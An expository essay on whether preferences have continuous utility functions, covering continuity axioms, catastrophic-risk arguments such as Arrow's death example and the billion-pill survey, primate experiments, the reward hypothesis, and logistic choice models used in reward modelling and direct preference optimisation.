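Lacking a utility function isn't a sign of irrationality either. Mandler points out that a strict priority is easy to describe and use, since the shopper only has to compare apples and then, if they are equal, bread. Lists of yes-or-no criteria can also be very efficient. By his formula, eleven criteria are enough to rank all 2,000 seats in the cinema, which form almost two million pairs. Knoblauch adds that groups can have strict priorities even if none of their members do. In her example, a senior executive makes every choice except those she is indifferent about, which she leaves to her deputy. The team may have no utility function even though each of them does.

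### Reasons for assuming continuity

Researchers assume continuity for several reasons, most of which concern the modeller's convenience. Only the claim that small errors do little harm is about people and their circumstances.

Continuity is sufficient for a utility function to exist, but not necessary. *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* gives the example of Teddy, who uses his leisure to watch half-hour television shows. He prefers 2 hours to 1½, but any amount in between is no better to him than 1½. His ranking is discontinuous at 2 hours, but the number of complete shows he can watch is still a valid utility function. The essay also notes that anyone whose choices between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms has a utility function, whether or not that function is continuous.

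A continuous utility function on a closed and bounded set of quantities always has a maximum, so there is a best option. Without continuity, there may be none. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and each number's utility is the number itself, except that 1 has utility 0. Then 0.9 is worse than 0.99, which is worse than 0.999, and so on, so no option is best.

Continuity also excludes many harmless jumps in utility. A jump leaves no best option only when utility drops at the point that better and better options approach. The tenant's utility jumps up when she reaches $1,000, so at $20 an hour she still has a best plan, which is to earn exactly $1,000. If her landlord demanded *more than* $1,000, she would have no best plan, because she could always earn slightly closer to $1,000 and work a little less. But she could still get as close as she liked to the best conceivable result,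 and if her employer pays in whole cents, earning $1,000.01 is best. Assuming continuity for this reason is therefore a convenience that saves the modeller from having to say "nearly best".

Continuity doesn't establish that small measurement errors do a person little harm, though this is important to know about her if it is true. Suppose the tenant's utility from having the whole rent rises smoothly over the last hundredth of a cent. Her utility is then continuous, but she can still lose the flat because of a one-cent mistake about her balance. Continuity implies only that some degree of precision would be enough, and nobody may be able to achieve it.

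A limit on the slope of a utility function restricts how much an error can change utility. For the tenant whose landlord accepts part payment, each extra dollar adds at most 0.0011 to utility, so a $10 error changes utility by at most 0.011. Anyone who wants values to be robust to error should argue for a limit like this and state its size.

Continuity alone doesn't guarantee that calculus applies, because calculus needs a slope and a continuous function can have kinks, where the slope is undefined. Even where a slope exists, it can mislead. At $999, the slope of the tenant's original function is 0.0001 per dollar, which doesn't reveal the jump a dollar away.

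Economists often derive continuity by assuming concavity. Uyanik and Khan give a new proof of the known result that a concave function is continuous everywhere inside its domain, though it can still jump at the edge. For example, someone's utility might be 0 with no water and 1 + w with any positive amount w. Concavity is a substantive assumption about what people value, and it doesn't hold for the tenant. If her utility were concave, $500 would be worth at least 0.55 to her, the average of her utilities at $0 and $1,000, but it is worth only 0.05.

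**Computable functions are continuous.** This is a basic theorem about machines that calculate with real numbers, which they receive only as readings with a margin of error. The margin can be made as small as needed, but never zero. The tenant's utility jumps from about 0.1 just below $1,000 to about 1.1 at $1,000, so no machine can calculate it to within 0.1 for every amount of money. To be right at $1,000, a machine would have to print a number near 1.1 after finitely many readings. But some amount just below $1,000 is consistent with all those readings, so the machine would print the same number for that amount, where the right answer is about 0.1.

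Even under the theorem, the machine can evaluate the tenant's utility at every amount except exactly $1,000, because it can wait until the readings show which side of $1,000 the amount is on. If balances are in whole cents, a program can compare them with $1,000 exactly, so the problem doesn't arise. One could apply the argument to people, since our senses also give only approximate readings. That would show that a person can't always tell which side of a threshold she is on, but she may still care a great deal which side it is.

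### What continuity implies about goods that can't be compared

Continuity can have strong consequences when combined with other assumptions, although many economists think of it as a technicality. The decision theorist Peter Wakker wrote in 1988 that assumptions of this kind are, by themselves, "merely 'technical'" and that no observation can refute them. He added that one should judge assumptions in combination, because together they can have consequences that none has alone. *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences* (Khan and Uyanık, 2018) shows how strong those consequences are.

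In one example, the options are all the numbers from 0 up, and someone chooses 1 over 0, 2 over 1, and 0 over 2. Suppose she is never indifferent between two different numbers and always prefers one of them. Since she prefers 1 to 0 but 0 to 2, the numbers must stop being better than 0 somewhere between 1 and 2. If her preference were continuous, the number at that point would be exactly as good to her as 0. She is never indifferent, so her preference isn't continuous. Samuel Eilenberg proved in 1941 that, on a connected set, a continuous preference that is complete and never indifferent must be transitive.

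Hugo Sonnenschein extended this in 1965 to people who are sometimes indifferent. For full transitivity to follow, their preferences need to satisfy only a weak form of it, in which anything better than an option is also better than whatever ties with that option, and anything worse than the option is also worse than whatever ties with it.

David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that if the options form a connected set, and a person's preference is continuous, transitive and *non-trivial* (she strictly prefers at least one option to another), then her preference is also complete, meaning that she can compare every pair of options.

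To see why, suppose someone is choosing between jobs that differ in pay and free time, both of which can vary by any amount. She can't compare job V, which pays well, with job W, which leaves her evenings free, but she prefers job X to both. If X changes little by little until it becomes V, it is better than both V and W at first but not at the end, so at some point Z it stops being better than both.

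The jobs just before Z are better than V and W, so by continuity Z is at least as good as each. But Z can't be strictly better than both, because then the jobs just after it would be too. So Z ties with one of them. If it ties with V, then V is at least as good as W, because Z is. If it ties with W, the same reasoning shows W is at least as good as V. Either way, she can compare V and W. A similar argument shows there is always some option better than both V and W, or worse than both, as long as her preference is non-trivial.

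This proof uses continuity in two ways:

- If options that are at least as good as B get closer and closer to A, then A is at least as good as B. (The mirror-image condition holds for options that are at most as good.)
- If A is strictly better than B, then so is everything close enough to A, and B can change slightly too.

The two conditions are equivalent for someone who can compare all outcomes, but someone who can't may satisfy only one of them. Schmeidler's theorem requires both. Suppose a person prefers one job to another exactly when it is at least as good in both pay and free time, and better in one. Her preference is transitive and satisfies the first condition, but it leaves many pairs unranked. It fails the second condition. If jobs A and B pay the same and A has more free time, she prefers A, but cutting A's pay by one cent leaves her with no preference between them. Uyanik and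 Khan use this kind of preference to show that a representation theorem published in 2020 is false as stated, because it left out the second condition.

She could instead require a job to be strictly better in both pay and free time. Her preference would then satisfy the second condition but fail the first. She would have no preference between the two jobs with equal pay, but she would prefer A if it paid one cent more.

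People who think some goods are incomparable therefore have to accept sudden changes like these or give up transitivity. Khan and Uyanık note that most theories of incomplete preferences drop part of the second condition. In a theory by Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, for example, a person has several utility functions and ranks two options only when all the functions agree. The first rule for jobs works this way, with one function for pay and another for free time. Khan and Uyanık call such preferences *fragile* because, for some options A and B, the person prefers A to B but can't compare some pairs of options arbitrarily close to them.

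Schmeidler's theorem doesn't settle which premise is wrong. It seems odd that a cent of pay could make the difference between a clear preference and none, but someone who is sure that careers or friendships can be incomparable could take the theorem as an argument against continuity. However, no one can assume continuity and transitivity on a connected set and still claim to take no position on whether everything is comparable. The same implication is hidden in the premises of Debreu's theorem. Khan and Uyanık show that, apart from the trivial case, its completeness premise is redundant and its transitivity premise is stronger than necessary.

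Schmeidler's theorem doesn't apply when the options come in separate pieces, but continuity still limits which options can be incomparable. Suppose the jobs are doctor and musician, each at any salary, so no series of small changes leads from one career to the other. Suppose also that she prefers more money within each career and can make at least one comparison between them, such as that a musician's life on a million a year is at least as good as a doctor's on $20,000. Khan and Uyanık prove that, if her preference is also continuous and transitive, she can compare every doctor's job with every musician's job. She can therefore find a doctor's job and a musician's job incomparable only if she refuses all comparisons between the two careers.

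### What counts as a small change

Whether a ranking counts as continuous depends on how an outcome is allowed to vary and on how the modeller describes it.

Uyanik and Khan discuss a function that Genocchi and Peano published in 1884. It is 0 when x and y are both 0, and otherwise

f(x, y) = 2xy² / (x² + y⁴).

Along any straight line through the origin, the function approaches 0 as x and y approach 0. At x = y = 0.01, it is about 0.02. But along the curve x = y², which includes the point x = 0.01 and y = 0.1, it equals 1 however close the point is to the origin. A researcher who changed one quantity at a time, or both in a fixed proportion, would conclude that this utility function was continuous. She would have to test along curves as well to be sure of finding the jump.

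Uyanik and Khan prove that such cases can't arise for baskets of goods if the person's ranking is complete and transitive and more is never worse. Under those conditions, seven definitions of continuity in the literature are equivalent, including one that requires continuity only along straight lines.

How the outcomes are described matters even more. If there are finitely many separate outcomes, the only outcome close enough to A is A itself, so every utility function is continuous and the assumption excludes nothing. For example, someone who ranks "alive" far above "dead" has a continuous utility function if those are the only two outcomes.

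Whether the tenant's utility jumps also depends on how outcomes are described. If they are described only by money, $999.99 and $1,000 are close, and her utility jumps between them. But suppose a researcher also describes whether the tenant is housed or evicted. Her utility is then m/10,000, plus 1 if she is housed. "Evicted with $999.99" is no longer close to "housed with $1,000", and her utility changes smoothly with money among outcomes with the same housing status.

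A researcher could also describe the outcomes by the number of days, d, that she goes without a home. If missing the rent means 90 days, the function m/10,000 + 1 − d/90 gives the same utilities as before. The set of outcomes is connected again, and the function is smooth. The jump is now in the landlord's rule, under which the last cent of the rent takes her from 90 days without a home to none. That seems a better account of what she cares about, since the number 1,000 doesn't matter to her in itself.

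A researcher who sees only bank balances can't use the richer description unless she finds out about the rent and the landlord's rule. Separating "housed" from "evicted" also means that, however much she learns about the value of money to a housed tenant, she can't use continuity to infer its value to an evicted one.

Continuity also means nothing without some limit on how outcomes can be redescribed. Debreu's 1964 work, which Knoblauch builds on, implies that any ranking with a utility function has a continuous one if the ranking itself defines which outcomes are close. Teddy's jump would then disappear, because 1 hour 59 minutes would count as close to 1 hour 30, which he likes equally, and not to 2 hours. For continuity to be a real claim about someone's values, researchers have to decide which outcomes are close before looking at how the person ranks them. However they define closeness,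 the shopper with a strict priority for divisible apples has no utility function, because the proof of that doesn't use closeness.

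## Continuity over probabilities and the case of catastrophic risk

Debreu's theorem starts from a ranking of sure outcomes and depends on which outcomes are close to each other. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern instead derived a utility function from a ranking of lotteries, which required closeness only between probabilities. Their theorem allows the tenant's jump at $1,000, but its continuity axiom implies that people should accept some chance of death for a few cents.

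### Measuring utility with lotteries

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the theorem with four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. The third is independence: if a person prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same odds. The fourth is continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is a break-even probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

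A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This utility is cardinal, so only its zero point and unit are arbitrary. In an example from *The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods*, a woman's utilities for three options are 10, 20 and 30, so she is indifferent between the middle option and an even chance of the other two. Utilities of 100, 200 and 350 would put the options in the same order, but she would then prefer the even chance, with an expected utility of 225, to the middle option.

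Under the Archimedean axiom, a small enough change in the odds leaves a strict preference unchanged. This leads to the same break-even probability. As the chance of A rises from 0 to 1, the lottery between A and C goes from worse than B to better. Independence ensures that the lottery improves all the way, so there is a single switching point, where it and B must be equally good, as with the balanced baskets of apples and bread.

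An economist can use break-even probabilities to measure the tenant's utility. He assigns a utility of 0 to getting nothing and 1 to getting $1,100. He then asks what chance of $1,100, with nothing otherwise, she would find as good as getting a given sum for certain. That chance is her utility for the sum.

| Sum for certain | Break-even chance of $1,100 |
|---|---|
| $500 | 4.5% |
| $900 | 8.1% |
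| $999 | 9.0% |
| $999.99 | 9.0% |
| $1,000 | 99.1% |

The last cent raises the break-even chance from about 9% to about 99%. This violates none of the axioms, because continuity requires only that every sum has a break-even chance, and nearby sums can have very different ones.

### Jumps in value on a scale without gaps

*The Smooth Value of Lumpy Goods* bases its main argument on this theorem. The essay responds to *Slices and Lumps*, legal scholar Lee Fennell's book about goods that people can't divide or don't value in small pieces. If such goods left people without utility functions, governments would find it much harder to compare policies. They would have to describe each possible result of a policy as a table of how much of every good each person has, rather than as a list with one number per person.

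Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers such goods, though Debreu's doesn't. It applies to Teddy and his half-hour television shows even if the leftover minutes bore him, so that his utility decreases as his viewing time rises from 1½ hours towards 2, then jumps up at 2.

The essay calls the resulting scale of utility "smooth", meaning that it has no gaps. Lotteries fill every gap left by a jump in the utility of money. On the tenant's original scale, for example, no sum of money has a utility of 0.6, because her utility jumps from about 0.1 to 1.1. But a 6-in-11 chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise, has that utility.

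The essay then argues that rationality also requires this combination. Teddy's jump at 2 hours is not irrational. But it does seem irrational for him to prefer 2 hours to 1½, yet choose the 1½ whenever the 2 hours come with any chance, however small, of getting only 1. The essay concedes that people often violate the axioms, and defends them only as standards for rational preferences.

The argument for allowing jumps over outcomes seems right. The argument for continuity over probabilities is less secure, because it relies on Teddy's case, where the worst possible outcome is an evening with less television rather than a catastrophe.

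### Five cents and death

*Valuing life* (Chanel and Chichilnisky, 2011) retells an example that Kenneth Arrow gave in 1966. Most people prefer 5 cents to 2 cents, and 2 cents to death. By the continuity axiom, they must also prefer 5 cents with a small enough chance of death to 2 cents for certain. Arrow admitted that this may sound "outrageous at first blush". Chanel and Chichilnisky calculate that if preventing one death is worth $5.5 million, a figure from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the three extra cents would make up for a risk of death of about 1 in 183 million.

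The standard reply is that people accept such trades all the time. Someone who drops a £5 note and then crosses the street may go back for it, although a car might kill her. This refutes the claim that nobody would risk death for a small gain. It doesn't prove that a rational person has to take such risks, because she might reject on reflection what she does out of habit.

Philosophers have therefore explored a compromise that keeps continuity for easy cases, where the three outcomes are close in value, and drops it when one of them is a catastrophe. But a chain of easy cases can add up to a hard one. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years and always values a longer life a little more than a shorter one. Her possible outcomes can be ranked in steps of one day, from living 40 years and a day down to immediate death.

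1. She would give up a certain 40 years for a gamble between one day more and one day less, if the chance of the extra day were high enough. If she simply maximises her expected number of days, her break-even chance is 1/2.
2. Now make the bad result one day worse. A higher chance of the extra day can make up for this. If she maximises expected days, a chance of 2/3 makes up for a possible loss of two days, and 3/4 for three.
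3. Repeat this all the way down the ladder. The chance of the extra day rises each time but never reaches certainty. When the bad result is the loss of all 14,610 days, her break-even chance is 14,610/14,611.
4. Each gamble is exactly as good as the one before it, so by transitivity the last is exactly as good as 40 years for certain.

She should therefore accept a risk of immediate death of up to 1 in 14,611 for one extra day of life. A more cautious person would demand better odds but still accept some risk. Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed in 2005 that, given independence and transitivity, continuity for neighbouring outcomes implies continuity for all outcomes. The argument above is useful against people who reject independence, because it needs only the trade-off in step 2. Adding a similar trade-off for improvements to the good result yields the full continuity axiom.

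The way out is to reject step 2 at some point on the ladder. The woman might say that having less than a year to live is a catastrophe, and that no chance of the extra day, short of certainty, makes up for changing the bad result from 365 days to 364. This is consistent, and she could still risk catastrophe for a large enough improvement. For example, on a ladder of ten outcomes where only the lowest is catastrophic, a rule might allow that risk only for a gain of at least seven rungs. Only someone on the second or third rung could then take it.

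This is hard to accept for anyone who values days of life continuously. If the woman maximises expected days until she reaches the boundary, she must regard a one-in-a-trillion chance of living only 364 days as worse than a 1-in-14,246 chance of living only 365.

An ordinary jump in value would not help her either, however large. The tenant with $1,000 would risk losing all of it for one more dollar if the risk were below about 1 in 11,000. To block the argument, the catastrophe has to be so bad that no odds can compensate for it. Some people may believe this about death or human extinction, but they can't support it merely by pointing out that these outcomes are much worse than others.

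### A billion pills

In February 1998, Chanel and Chichilnisky emailed Arrow's problem to members of a French research centre for quantitative economics. They asked them to imagine a billion identical pills, one of which was lethal. Anyone who swallowed one and survived would get €152,450 (a million francs) tax-free. Of the 64 who replied, 33 refused to take a pill. In January 2009, the researchers put the question to 57 of the same people and 63 new ones, and 77 of the 120 refused.

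If money and risk trade off at a constant rate, each refusal implies the person values her life at more than €152 trillion, or about seven times the world's annual output in 1998. If a life is valued at $5.5 million, a one-in-a-billion risk of death is worth about half a cent. Poor statistical training probably doesn't explain the refusals, because 84% of the participants had taken or taught graduate courses in statistics.

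Chanel and Chichilnisky conclude that the continuity axiom is at fault. They replace it with an axiom that requires sensitivity to rare events, and derive a rule that combines expected utility with a response to extremes. For finitely many options, they liken the rule to a weighted average of expected utility and the utility of the worst possible outcome.

For example, suppose expected utility has a weight of 0.9 and the worst outcome a weight of 0.1, and death has a utility of −10, with 0 for life as it is. Any chance of death, however small, then lowers an option's value by 1, so a person should take the pill only if the prize adds more than about 1.1 to her utility. This fits the answers of the three participants who said the amount wasn't big enough. Their answers rule out an absolute priority for survival, but they also fit ordinary expected utility with a very low utility for death.

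The proposed rule has trouble with everyday risks. People who refuse the pill might still die that day in some other way, so death is the worst possible outcome whether or not they take it. The penalty then applies to both options and cancels out, so the rule favors taking the pill whenever that has the higher expected utility. The rule can predict a refusal only if people forget about their other risks when they think about the pill. One participant who switched from refusing to accepting mentioned those risks: "I take much bigger risks in everyday life without such a high reward".

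Of the 57 people who answered both times, 15 changed their minds, 12 of them from yes to no. Nine of the 15 had had children in between, and several said they were now thinking about their families. That would be a good reason to regard death as worse than before, and expected utility theory can accommodate such a change.

The question was hypothetical and used only one probability. Chanel and Chichilnisky suggest that those who refused may have focused on the frightening event and disregarded how unlikely it was. If so, the refusals are better evidence of what people paid attention to than of what they value on reflection.

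### What experiments can show about a limit

In *Nonhuman Primates Satisfy Utility Maximization in Compliance with the Continuity Axiom*, Ferrari-Toniolo, Bujold and colleagues (2021) ran a more systematic test with four male macaques. On each trial, a monkey chose between a middle amount of fruit juice, B, and a gamble between a larger amount, A, and a smaller one, C. The researchers varied the probability of A in steps of 0.1 or 0.125 and repeated each choice many times.

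In every combination the researchers tested, the monkeys mostly chose B when A was unlikely and mostly chose the gamble when A was likely. The researchers estimated the break-even probability from the point where the monkeys chose each option half the time. This probability changed in sensible ways. For example, it rose when B increased from 0.25 to 0.35 ml, because the gamble then had to be better to match B.

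One part of the experiment also bears on continuity over outcomes. The researchers increased A in steps of 0.01 ml for one monkey, and its break-even probability fell gradually. Of the 25 average values, 24 were within the range predicted by a smooth curve fitted to the others. The monkey showed no sudden break like the one the tenant would have produced, at least for juice and in steps of that size.

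A later study of two macaques, *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026), found a similar pattern in the brain. The animals' choices were consistent with the axiom, and neurons in the amygdala, a region involved in valuing rewards, responded equally to combinations of probability and amount that the animal liked equally.

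Reading utilities directly from break-even probabilities also requires the independence axiom, for which the evidence is less favourable. *Risky choice* tested the axiom on three monkeys and found few outright reversals of preference but many gradual shifts. A model in which the animals treat probabilities as larger or smaller than they are explained their choices better than expected utility did, so a break-even probability of 9% may not mean a utility of exactly 0.09.

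None of these experiments addresses Arrow's problem. The worst outcome for a monkey was a trial with little or no juice, and the probabilities were far larger than one in a billion. Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues note that nobody had tested the axiom on humans. They also note that no experiment can detect a violation in the strict mathematical sense, because that would take infinitely many tests with ever smaller probabilities.

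*Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data* (Lim and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an exact test of whether a finite set of choices between lotteries fits expected utility, which goes back to Peter Fishburn in 1975. The test treats every choice as a strict preference and does not involve continuity. For each choice, it subtracts the probabilities in the rejected lottery from those in the chosen one. The choices fit expected utility if and only if no weighted average of these differences is zero for every outcome.

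So the observed choices of a person who would refuse any risk of death for money are always consistent with an ordinary utility function, as are those of the shopper with a strict priority for apples. Suppose the most attractive prize she has turned down is worth 1 to her, and the smallest risk she has refused is one in a billion. A utility of −2 billion for death explains all her refusals, and a lower one would explain refusals of smaller risks.

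Accepting the pill is much more informative than refusing it, since experiments can confirm particular instances of the Archimedean axiom but can't refute any. If someone takes the pill at a risk of one in a billion, then by independence she would also take it at any smaller risk, which is what the axiom requires for that prize and that danger. The 31 people who said yes in 1998 therefore satisfied the axiom in this case, provided they meant what they said. The 33 who refused may or may not have violated it.

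### Utility without the axiom

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed what the theorem becomes without the continuity axiom. As Shakerinava and colleagues state his result, preferences between lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence if and only if they can be represented by a utility vector, which is a list of numbers for each outcome. The person prefers the lottery with the higher expected value in the first entry, and uses each later entry only to break ties in the earlier ones. If the continuity axiom also holds, one entry is enough.

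Hausner's theorem provides the missing representation for the shopper who gives apples strict priority. She can rank lotteries by the expected amount of apples, breaking ties by the expected amount of bread. She would turn down a sack of bread if it came with a one-in-a-million chance of losing a gram of apples.

Shakerinava and colleagues apply the theorem to a single outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe one. This violates continuity. Suppose A and B are safe and A is better. A gamble between A and the catastrophe is better than B when the risk is zero and worse than B at any higher risk, so no probability makes the two equally good. A utility with two entries, compared in order, can represent these preferences. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and the catastrophe gets (−1, 0). The expected first entry is minus the probability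 of catastrophe. AI systems can also plan with utilities of this kind.

The vector shows how demanding an absolute priority for survival would be. When two options carry some risk of death, the person must choose the one with the lower risk, however small the difference. If going out to meet a friend carries a risk of two in a billion and staying at home carries a risk of one in a billion, she has to stay at home. Real options almost never carry exactly equal risks, so friendship, money and pleasure would hardly ever affect what she does. This strengthens the reply about crossing the road, because she can't answer that she would lose only a few small gains.

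She could try to avoid this by ignoring any risk below one in a million. But then she would ignore each of ten thousand separate risks of nine in ten million, which add up to almost 1%. Given these alternatives, continuity over probabilities seems a reasonable requirement for most considered preferences, including those about death. It requires her to accept some risk for a given gain, but lets her decide how small that risk must be.

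### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, the axiom helps determine which goals a designer can express as a reward. Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) investigated exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They define a goal as a preference between lotteries over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions.

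The four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern guarantee a utility for each complete history. The reward for a step could then be the change in utility it causes, but calculating that change might require remembering everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom so that the reward depends only on the latest step. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step. If the factor is 0.9, two histories whose values differ by 10 will differ by 9 when that step is put in front of both.

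They prove that a goal satisfies all five axioms if and only if a reward r and a factor γ exist such that

utility of (step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) × utility of the rest.

The hypothesis therefore depends on continuity over probabilities but not over outcomes. For example, it allows a reward of 1 for paying the rent in full and 0 for paying all but the last cent.

Bowling and colleagues discuss a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A single number can represent all three if the designer accepts some tiny additional risk for a faster trip. If safety has absolute priority, the goal violates continuity and needs a vector to represent it.

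Designers often set a limit on risk instead, and ask the system to do as well as it can within that limit. Bowling and colleagues show that goals of this type can violate independence as well as continuity. Suppose the taxi may cause at most one expected accident per million trips, and that faster trips are better within that limit. Route A takes 20 minutes and route B takes an hour, and both are perfectly safe. Route C takes 20 minutes but causes two accidents per million trips. The designer prefers A to B and B to C. If the taxi chooses at random between A and C, the result is better than B as long as the probability of C is at most one half. Above one half, the taxi breaks the limit and the result is worse than B. No probability makes the designer indifferent between the random choice and B, even though the designer is willing to accept some accidents for a faster trip.

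## How noisy choices are turned into smooth utility estimates

Near the break-even point, the macaques in the juice experiment sometimes chose the gamble and sometimes the sure amount. People's choices vary in the same way, so economists, psychologists and AI researchers usually treat a choice as the result of utility plus noise. They use how often someone picks A over B to estimate how much more utility A gives that person.

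The utility functions researchers infer from noisy choices are nearly always smooth. That may be because people's values are smooth, but the smoothness can also come from the noise model, the type of function they fit, the penalty that keeps their estimates finite, or pooling different people's answers.

### The logistic rule

In a *random utility model*, each option has a fixed utility, but the person choosing responds to that utility plus a random error. She picks A over B if A's total is higher. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927, with errors that follow the normal bell curve. The most common version today uses a slightly lopsided curve, the Gumbel or extreme-value distribution, in which an error is below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)). It is popular mainly because it gives a simple formula for the probability of choosing A in terms of the utility gap,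 g = u(A) − u(B).

1. Suppose the error on A is x. She picks A if the error on B is less than x + g. The probability of that is exp(−t·e^(−g)), where t stands for e^(−x).
2. The value of t varies from choice to choice. It is greater than s exactly when x is less than −ln s, which has probability e^(−s). So t has the density e^(−t).
3. To average over t, integrate e^(−t) × exp(−t·e^(−g)) from 0 to infinity. The result is 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

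The chance that she picks A is therefore

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^(−g)).

Under the logistic rule, the probability of choosing one option over another depends on how much higher its utility is. The probability is 50% for a gap of 0, 73% for a gap of 1, and 95% for a gap of 3. A derivation from EPFL, a Swiss technical university, reaches this rule by showing that the difference between two independent Gumbel-distributed errors has a logistic distribution.

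Duncan Luce derived the same formula in 1959 without using error terms, by assuming that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on the other options available. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had already used it in 1952 for paired comparisons such as taste tests. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) gives the original version, in which every item has a positive strength and A beats B with probability (strength of A)/(strength of A + strength of B). If utility is the logarithm of strength, this is the logistic rule.

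Daniel McFadden, who made the rule a standard tool in economics, came to it by thinking about how people differ. As he recalled in Access Magazine, he was working on choices such as whether to drive or take the bus, where people can't choose a little more of one and a little less of the other. Each traveller switches all at once at some tipping point, but tastes vary, so the share of people who drive changes gradually as costs change.

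McFadden tested the method on BART, a rail system then under construction around San Francisco. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. His team predicted 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He said they were partly right for the wrong reasons, because they had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport and how many would take the bus. So the close match is good evidence that such models can predict totals, but weaker evidence that they measured any traveller's utility correctly.

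Companies that train chatbots use the same rule, but call utility a "score" or "reward". They show people two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. A neural network, the *reward model*, learns to give each response a score r. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, on the assumption that people prefer response y to response z with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z)))). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives this formula, the Bradley–Terry model, as the special case in which the difference in quality between two responses has a logistic distribution.

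### When one option always wins

If someone picks A over B 95 times in 100, the odds are 19 to 1 and the estimated utility gap is ln 19, or about 2.94. With only 100 choices, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.0 to 3.8.

If she picks A all 100 times, there is no finite estimate of the gap, because a larger gap always fits better. The probability of her choosing A every time is 0.8% if the gap is 3, 51% if it is 5, and 99.5% if it is 10. The data support a lower bound of about 3.5, since with a smaller gap that probability would be less than 5%, but they support no upper bound. She may have a firm rule never to take B, or she may have a gap of 10 and take B about once in 22,000 choices.

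Glickman (2026), in *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players*, discusses the same problem for a player who wins five games out of five. Statisticians solve it by *regularisation*, which means adding something to the calculation that favours moderate estimates. One way, ridge regularisation, subtracts a multiple of the squared utilities from the measure of fit. Another is to pretend that each option won a few extra comparisons, or a fraction of one, against the other. To choose that number, Glickman suggests asking how likely A would be to win again if all you knew was that it had won once. Applied to the two records above, his formula gives these gaps:

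| Extra wins for each side | Chance of A after one win in one | Gap from 95 in 100 | Gap from 100 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.94 | Not finite |
| 1/98 | 99% | 2.94 | 9.19 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 2.85 | 5.30 |
| 1 | 67% | 2.77 | 4.62 |

The statistician's choice of regulariser hardly affects the estimate for the person who wavers, but it doubles or halves the estimate for the person who doesn't, because it determines how far above the lower bound her estimated gap is.

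Statisticians often choose the strength of the regulariser by *cross-validation*, in which they fit the model to part of the data at each strength and see which one best predicts the rest. Glickman warns that this may not determine the right strength when one side nearly always wins. If A always wins, A also wins every comparison held back for the test, so the weakest regulariser tried always looks best.

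Comparisons with other options can keep the estimates finite. Lester Ford proved in 1957 that all the estimates are finite unless the options can be split into two groups so that every comparison between the groups went the same way. Suppose a person always picks A over B, but picks A over C only 90 times in 100 and C over B only 90 times in 100. No such split exists, so the estimates are finite. The utility gaps between A and C and between C and B are each ln 9, or about 2.2. Together they suggest that A's utility is about 4.4 above B's, which would make the person choose A over B about 99% of the time.

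A series of intermediate options like this can show that a strong preference is finite. If she follows a firm rule, though, she always chooses options that keep the rule over options that break it, so any series that runs from one kind to the other has a step where her choices never vary. But finding such a step doesn't prove that she has a firm rule, because the gap between the two options may just be too large for her to have slipped in the choices recorded so far.

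Reward models have the same problem. According to *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026), they commonly fail by fitting preference probabilities that approach 1. The paper adds a penalty for moving too far from a starting distribution, which keeps the difference in scores finite.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) surveys methods that train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known, DPO, keeps the logistic rule and tends to overfit when people always choose the same way. A variant called IPO replaces the rule with a target. It gives a margin of z between two responses a penalty of (z − 1)² each time people choose the first and (z + 1)² each time they choose the second. The total penalty is lowest at a margin of 0.9 if people choose the first response 95% of the time, and at 1 if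 they always choose it. Under the logistic rule, the same change raises the margin from 2.94 to infinity, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which rule is right.

Both methods also measure how consistently people choose, which isn't the same as how much they care. Nearly everyone offered $11 or $10 takes the $11 every time, so the logistic rule gives an enormous utility gap for a difference of one dollar. This is correct within the random utility model, because its unit of utility is the size of the noise, and comparing two numbers involves almost none. But someone who compares this gap with one from a harder choice, such as between two jobs, would conclude that the extra dollar matters more than the choice of job.

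### From single choices to sequences of actions

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the logistic rule to behaviour that unfolds over time. An action may bring no immediate benefit, so the program compares actions by their long-run value, which is the reward for the action plus whatever reward can follow. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(β × long-run value), where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The program looks for the reward function that makes the observed sequences most probable.

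Suppose a driver can reach work in 10 minutes by passing a school or in 14 by going around it. Her reward is −1 for each minute and −w for passing the school. The turn onto the detour has no value in itself, but the detour's long-run value is −14 and the direct route's is −10 − w, so the difference is w − 4. If she takes the detour on 95 mornings in 100, then β(w − 4) = 2.94. With β = 1, avoiding the school is worth 6.9 minutes to her. With β = 0.5, it is worth 9.9.

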